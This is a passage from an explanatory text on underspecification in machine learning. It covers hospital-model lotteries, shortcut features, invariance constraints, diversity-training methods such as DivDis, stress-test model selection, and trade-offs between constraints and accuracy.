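One weakness of the comparison with all equally good selections is that they can be identified only afterwards. When the hospital allocates places, it doesn't know who will be qualified, so it cannot randomly draw one of the 60 selections in the small example. Choosing at random from all ten people would on average select only three qualified people instead of four.

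The hospital could run a partial lottery. In the version Jain and colleagues tested, 75 of every 100 places go to the patients with the highest scores, and a weighted lottery among the next 50 patients fills the other 25. This reduced the share of places that went to qualified patients by about one percentage point in some settings and about two in others. It also made outcomes vary, but not by much when places were scarce. With places for a quarter of patients, a patient had the same outcome in two lottery selections 94% of the time.

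Jain and colleagues support lotteries by arguing that people have claims to a good, based for instance on need, and that fairness means satisfying those claims in proportion to their strength. Two patients with equal need should then have equal chances, whereas a fixed ranking always favours the one who looks slightly more certain to qualify. Singh and Castillo, however, cite research finding that the people involved often dislike randomised decisions. A lottery is also harder to defend when nothing is scarce, because a lender with enough money for every good loan would be rejecting people at random for no benefit.

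A lottery near the cutoff does not help people whom every model ranks far below it. Jain and colleagues found that Black patients had systematically lower scores than equally sick white patients under all the equally good models. Choosing among those models at random or averaging them would not correct this. The hospital would need data that better measure how sick these patients are.

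## Narrowing the choice: data, constraints and tests

Suppose two predictors score the same on every measure a pipeline uses, including training loss and validation score. To get a particular one, a developer has to add either information about how a predictor should behave where the two differ or a preference between them.

The remedies below differ in what they add. The last column shows each remedy's effect in the hospital record example, where two fields are identical and every predictor (1 − a)x₁ + a·x₂ is perfect until the second field fails.

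| Remedy | What it adds | Effect in the two-field example |
|---|---|---|
| More records of the same kind | Precision | None |
| Records in which the fields differ | Labels for inputs the old data did not cover | Only a = 0 still fits |
| A penalty on large weights | A preference unrelated to the task | a = 0.5 |
| A rule against using the second field | Knowledge of the task | a = 0 |
| Training for diversity, then a few labels | Varied candidates and a way to choose | a = 0, if it is among the candidates |
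| Selection by stress test | A measurement of finished models | The run that relies least on the second field |

Averaging models, abstaining and holding lotteries can limit the harm when models disagree, but none of them adds information about which model is right.

### More data and different data

More data of the same kind helps when a tie is only approximate. Suppose the second field is a noisy copy of the first, with noise of variance 0.01, and the labels contain noise of variance 0.5. With n records, the standard error of the estimated a is about

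√(0.5 / (0.01·n)) ≈ 7.1/√n

which is 0.71 for 100 records and 0.07 for 10,000. If the copy is exact, the 0.01 becomes zero and no number of records is enough.

Records in which the two fields are unrelated are far more informative, because the difference between the fields then has variance 2 instead of 0.01. Once the ordinary records have fixed the sum of the weights, m such records give a standard error of 0.5/√m for *a*. Twenty-five of them determine *a* as precisely as 5,000 records with the noisy copy.

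Such counterexamples can still have little effect if they are rare. Suppose they make up 1% of the training records, the other 99% have identical fields, and the labels contain no noise. The loss is then lowest at a = 0, but gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 takes about 350 steps to halve a. A developer who stops when the loss levels off may miss most of the benefit. Giving the counterexamples more weight makes a shrink faster.

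Developers can also discard data from which a model learns the shortcut. Fazla and Hashemi (2026) found in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* that common scores for the usefulness of training examples mostly reflect the shortcut. They scored the difficulty of the relevant features separately and used those scores to choose which examples to keep. Ordinary training on the chosen examples, as little as 10% of the data, did better than leading methods for removing shortcuts. The method requires some examples that break the link between shortcut and label, and the original hospital records contain none.

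Another source of such examples is data from several environments, such as different hospitals. Invariant learning looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. If the two fields always agree, data from ten hospitals is no better than data from one. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. The paper measures diversity by a number γ, which is larger when the typical values of the shortcut features vary more between environments for the same relevant features. When γ is zero, even unlimited data can leave the right features undetermined.

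For one kind of shift, they find that the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

1 / (number of environments × γ²)

Doubling the number of environments therefore leaves the total number of examples unchanged, while doubling γ cuts it to a quarter. The environments also have to differ in every shortcut the model might use. If hospitals use different cameras but order tests at the same times of day, comparing them cannot show that a model relies on the timing of tests.

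Zhou and colleagues also construct cases in which the data are sufficient to determine the right features, but no efficient algorithm can find them, assuming that a certain search problem is hard. This is a worst-case result, and typical datasets may be easier.

Varied data can decide between predictors that fit the original data equally well, but they only reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut that adds information of its own. In the earlier variant, x₁ and x₂ are both noisy measurements of y. If the training data pool equal numbers of records from before and after x₂ fails, the best linear predictor's weight on x₂ falls from 1/3 to 2/15. It does not reach zero, because x₂ is still useful for half of the records. To eliminate the remaining weight, the developer has to add a preference for features that work in both conditions.

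Preference data for language models raise the same problem. If people tend to prefer longer answers, or if better answers tend to be longer, a model learns to favour length, and more comparisons of the same kind will not correct it. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, add "ties", which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in an irrelevant feature such as length. A coin toss decides which answer the data record as preferred. If the model's rewards for the two answers differ by m, the average loss on a tie is

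−½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

The loss on a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the difference in reward, m, is zero, and rises to 1.13 when m is 2. A tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent between the answers, so one method selects the ties with the largest differences in reward. In experiments, these ties reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ones. The method works only if someone knows which feature is irrelevant and can change it without changing the quality of the answer.

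### Constraints on features and behaviour

A developer who knows that the second field is unreliable can simply remove it. Another option is to require invariance, for example by training on copies of the records that have random noise of variance s² in the second field but keep their labels. The expected loss becomes

(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + s²w₂²

which is zero only when w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. One can also penalise a model for giving the wrong reasons. An expert marks the features that should not matter, and training adds a penalty on the model's gradient with respect to them. In the example, the penalty is proportional to a², so it also leads to a = 0.

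None of these constraints raises the held-out error in the example, but neither would a constraint on the wrong field. A rule against using x₁ gives a = 1, which is also perfect on the held-out test but fails badly in use. When a pipeline is underspecified, good held-out performance is therefore no evidence that a constraint is correct.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* includes a small experiment with the model that predicts acute kidney injury. The team retrained one version without timestamps, because the time of a test partly reflects hospital routine. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct at each share of cases caught, adjusted for how common the condition is. The new model scored 0.368, and the 15 models with timestamps scored between 0.346 and 0.366.

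Even with the timestamps removed, a small classifier attached to the retrained model could identify which six-hour part of the day a record came from with 85% accuracy. Other features, such as which tests the staff ordered, evidently reveal the time. Neither this result nor the unchanged score shows whether the model still uses the time for its predictions.

Clinical knowledge can also constrain the direction of an effect. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, trained boosted trees to predict whether patients would survive ten years after treatment for prostate cancer. Some learned relationships were implausible. With other features held fixed, predicted survival rose and fell irregularly as tumour stage increased, even though the training set had more than 68,000 patients.

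The researchers asked five clinicians how each feature should affect survival. After further discussion with one clinician, they settled on nine features for which a higher value should never improve predicted survival, including age, tumour stage and the level of prostate-specific antigen. They then retrained the model under these constraints. The AUC was 0.77 both with and without them.

Vallon and colleagues repeated the comparison with training sets of 100 to 8,000 patients, using 300 random samples of each size. The constraints improved performance at 100 and 200 patients, where the data alone give a poor estimate, but made no visible difference to performance with larger sets. The predictions and explanations of the constrained and unconstrained models grew more alike with more data, but the difference levelled off well above zero. The constraints thus selected a different, equally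 accurate model that clinicians would find easier to accept. The study did not test whether this model would predict better at hospitals outside the database.

### Training models to be different

Developers often do not know which feature is the shortcut. They can then train several models that rely on different features and decide between them afterwards. The method of Teney and colleagues works as follows:

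1. Train several networks at once on the same data, each with the usual loss.
2. For each training example and each pair of networks, add a penalty equal to the squared cosine of the angle between their input gradients. The penalty is zero when the gradients are perpendicular, so that small changes in the input affect the two outputs independently.
3. Penalise any part of a gradient that points away from realistic images, using a simple model of such images learned from unlabelled examples.
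4. Turn off both penalties and fine-tune each network on only those parts of the image to which it is more sensitive than the others are.
5. Choose the two best networks, and train a new one on the parts of the image that either of them uses. Repeat this for as long as accuracy improves.

Step 3 is necessary because an image has thousands of pixels, and without this step networks can satisfy the independence penalty by reacting to different isolated pixels while still treating each natural image the same way. The unlabelled examples should include the new conditions. In the two-field example, if all the unlabelled records had identical fields, the penalty in step 3 would push every model towards a = 0.5.

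Independence also does not guarantee that any of the models is robust. In the two-field example, the gradients (1 − a, a) and (1 − b, b) are perpendicular when a = 0 and b = 1. They are also perpendicular when a = 0.25 and b = 1.5, but then both models rely on the field that will fail.

Teney and colleagues tested the method on collages of four small pictures showing two kinds of digit, an item of clothing and a vehicle. All four pictures indicate the label in the training data, but only one does in each of the four test sets. Ordinary training gave 99.8% accuracy on the test set where the simplest digits indicate the label, and about 50%, which is chance, on the other three. The full method, with eight networks, averaged 85.4% across the test sets, counting the best network for each. Training directly on data from the test conditions gave 85.5%. The independence penalty alone reached only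 79.2%, even with 128 networks.

They also used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, to test how well a model detects tumours in images from a hospital that supplied no training data. The method used features from an existing network and trained only new classifiers on them. Accuracy at the new hospital was 82.5%, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training. The existing network therefore contained useful features that its classifier had not used, although the results depended heavily on which network they started from.

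These figures are for perfect selection, in which the researchers used labels from the test conditions to pick the best model. The best model at one unseen hospital was usually not the best at another. Labels for 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, would have been enough to rank the models almost perfectly, but a developer with no labels from the new hospital would not know which model to use.

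### Several heads and a few labels

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, make this choice part of the method, which they call DivDis. They train one network that ends in two or more "heads", each of which makes its own prediction. All the heads must fit the labelled training data. On unlabelled data from the new conditions, training also minimises the mutual information between their predictions, a measure of how much one prediction reveals about the other:

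KL( p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) ‖ p(ŷ₁)p(ŷ₂) )

For balanced yes-or-no predictions, the mutual information between two heads' predictions is one bit if the heads always agree or always disagree. Constant disagreement counts the same because a head that always gives the opposite of another's answer must use the same features. The mutual information is zero when the predictions are independent. Another penalty keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix, which prevents a head from giving every new example the same label.

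The developer then labels a few examples on which the heads disagree most and keeps the most accurate head. In a yes-or-no version of the two-field example, one head might use the sign of x₁ and the other the sign of x₂. One correctly labelled record in which the signs differ would be enough to choose between them.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of land birds and water birds, altered so that every water bird in the training data appeared on a water background and every land bird on a land background. They measured each method's accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it classified worst. DivDis reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Choosing the better network from that ensemble gave 36.0%, because ordinary training had not produced a good one. With four labels from the new conditions, DivDis beat two other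 methods that used 128. On Camelyon17, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, while the best of the other methods that used unlabelled data reached 86.7%.

DivDis did much worse on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs. Its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for JTT, a method that retrains with more weight on examples the first model got wrong. However, JTT needed group labels to tune its settings, and tuning on average accuracy instead reduced its accuracy on that group to 40.6%. The original CelebA data include some examples that contradict the shortcut, so a method can learn from them by giving them more weight. DivDis is meant for data in which several solutions fit almost perfectly.

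In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that DivDis and a related method, D-BAT, depend heavily on how often the shortcut gives the right answer in the unlabelled data. DivDis worked best when the shortcut was right half the time. D-BAT, which trains models to disagree as much as possible, worked best when the shortcut was always wrong. Away from its best setting, a method could lose up to 30 percentage points of accuracy.

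DivDis is sensitive to this because its training penalises mutual information between heads. If the shortcut is right on 75% of the unlabelled examples, a correct head and a shortcut head agree on 75% of them. For balanced labels, their mutual information is about 0.19 bits, so training penalises the pair of heads the developer wants.

Benoit and colleagues also found that using the second-best choice of architecture and pretraining could lower accuracy by up to 20 points. They could make one architecture succeed and another fall to chance, or the reverse, by changing only the unlabelled data. Using more than two models did not meaningfully improve results, though the collage results suggest that more can help when the data contain several separate cues. Diversity training therefore finds solutions that ordinary training misses, but the unlabelled data and the network's inductive bias still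 influence which ones.

### Choosing a model by stress test

A developer can select a model by stress test without changing the training method. The developer trains many copies, keeps those with nearly equal held-out scores and chooses the one that does best on a test of the required behaviour.

Choosing the best single copy of a model can work better than averaging the copies' predictions. D'Amour and colleagues compared the best of their 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers with ensembles of up to 50. Averaging improved accuracy substantially on ordinary photographs. On pixelated photographs, where the copies varied most, even the full ensemble did no better than the best single copy.

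However, selection can only choose among the models that training produced. If accuracy on pixelated images follows a bell curve with the reported mean of 19.7% and standard deviation of 2.4 points, the best of 50 copies will classify only about 25% of them correctly. In the experiments where almost every random start led to a colour-based solution, no amount of selection among ordinary runs would have found a reliable shape-based one.

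The chosen copy may also owe part of its score to luck. If real differences between copies have variance τ² and the test adds independent noise of variance s², then the share of the winner's apparent advantage that should remain on fresh examples is

τ² / (τ² + s²)

For pixelation, the noise in the ImageNet results was small enough for practically all of the advantage of choosing the best copy to remain. For changes in brightness, the copies' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, and noise could account for up to about half of the variance. Choosing the best copy on that test might therefore bring half the apparent improvement.

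Testing a copy on fresh examples corrects for luck but does not show whether it has other weaknesses. D'Amour and colleagues ran 12 stress tests on 100 copies of BERT, fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The tests included HANS, which checks for reliance on word overlap, and others that added spelling errors or irrelevant phrases. Two versions of the same test often ranked the copies similarly, with rank correlations of 0.8 for spelling errors and for antonyms. Correlations between tests of different weaknesses were mostly between −0.3 and 0.5, and those between HANS and the other tests were between −0.1 and 0.2.

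Suppose a developer tests 100 copies of a model and picks the one with the best score, which will typically be 2.5 standard deviations above average. If scores follow a bell curve and a second test has a correlation of 0.1 with the first, the chosen copy should be only 0.25 standard deviations above average on the second test. It has about a 60% chance of scoring above average there. With a correlation of 0.8, it would be two standard deviations above average.

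Weak correlations between test results also limit how many requirements selection can satisfy. If a fifth of the copies pass each test and the results are independent, about four out of 100 copies will pass two tests, and on average fewer than one will pass three. A developer with many requirements would have to build some of them into training. The tests also have to match the application, and D'Amour and colleagues recommend developing better ways to design them rather than relying on a standard set.

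### When constraints cost accuracy

D'Amour and colleagues suggest that constraints should not reduce held-out performance when underspecification is the main problem. In one sense this is true by definition. If the near-optimal set with tolerance ε contains a predictor that satisfies the constraint, the best such predictor has an expected loss at most ε above the lowest possible. Researchers still have to establish in each case whether the set contains such a predictor and whether training can find it.

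The prostate model is a good example of a constraint that did not measurably reduce performance. The kidney model is a weaker example, because other features still carried the information about time. A constraint may leave performance unchanged because an equally good alternative exists, or because the model can still use the information that the constraint was meant to exclude.

A constraint does reduce accuracy when it excludes information that helps, as a rule against using x₂ would in the variant with two noisy measurements. It also reduces accuracy when the correct answers violate the constraint, for example when a lender must approve two groups at equal rates but one group repays more often.

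Constraints can also increase a model's error in combination even if none does so alone. Suppose robustness requires a model to ignore the second field because it may fail, and fairness requires it to ignore the first because it reveals a patient's age. A model can still predict the original data perfectly under either rule alone, but under both it can use neither field, and the lowest expected squared error it can achieve is 1.

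Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, describe many trade-offs as conflicts over which changes should affect a model's predictions. On their account, fairness requires predictions to stay the same when a protected attribute changes, and robustness requires stable behaviour when the environment changes. Explanations require the model to respond to relevant changes and ignore irrelevant ones. Accuracy on the original data, however, rewards using any feature that helps predict the label.

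The researchers argue that causal knowledge can reduce these conflicts by showing which influences to block. In their simulation, a model predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Age affects laboratory results, which are a legitimate basis for prediction, and insurance type, which they treat as an unfair stand-in for age. Records also contain artefacts specific to each hospital. Penalising any link between predictions and age suppressed the influence of the laboratory results as well as insurance type. This substantially reduced accuracy and the quality of explanations, and did not improve robustness.

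A model that used the causal diagram to drop only the unwanted features did best on fairness, privacy and explanation. A method with less causal knowledge, trained on data from several hospitals, did best at a hospital outside its training data. The simulation shows that a precise constraint can require a much smaller trade-off than a broad one, but it favours the causal model because the researchers generated the data from the same diagram they gave the model, and in practice the diagram may be wrong. Binkyte and colleagues also accept that some conflicts remain, for instance when people consider it unfair to use a real causal influence.

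The best evidence on what is lost by making large language models explainable comes from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model whose score for each possible token is an exact sum of contributions from internal concepts. Training matches many of these concepts to a library of more than 33,000 that people can understand, and the rest remain unnamed.

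Madsen and colleagues compared models with and without this structure over a thousandfold range of training compute. Models with the structure performed slightly worse, but the gap did not grow with scale. The finished model's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The benchmark comparison does not isolate the effect of the structure, because the models also differed in their data and training methods. An exact breakdown into concepts also does not ensure that another training run would rely on the same concepts.

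A developer can estimate how much a constraint lowers performance by training several copies of a model with it and several without. If their held-out scores overlap, the constraint is compatible with near-optimal performance. A clear drop is harder to interpret, because the optimiser may have missed a good solution that satisfies the constraint. For example, when Teney and colleagues forced their networks' gradients to lie exactly along the data, training failed in early experiments with networks that had hidden layers, but a softer penalty with the same aim worked.
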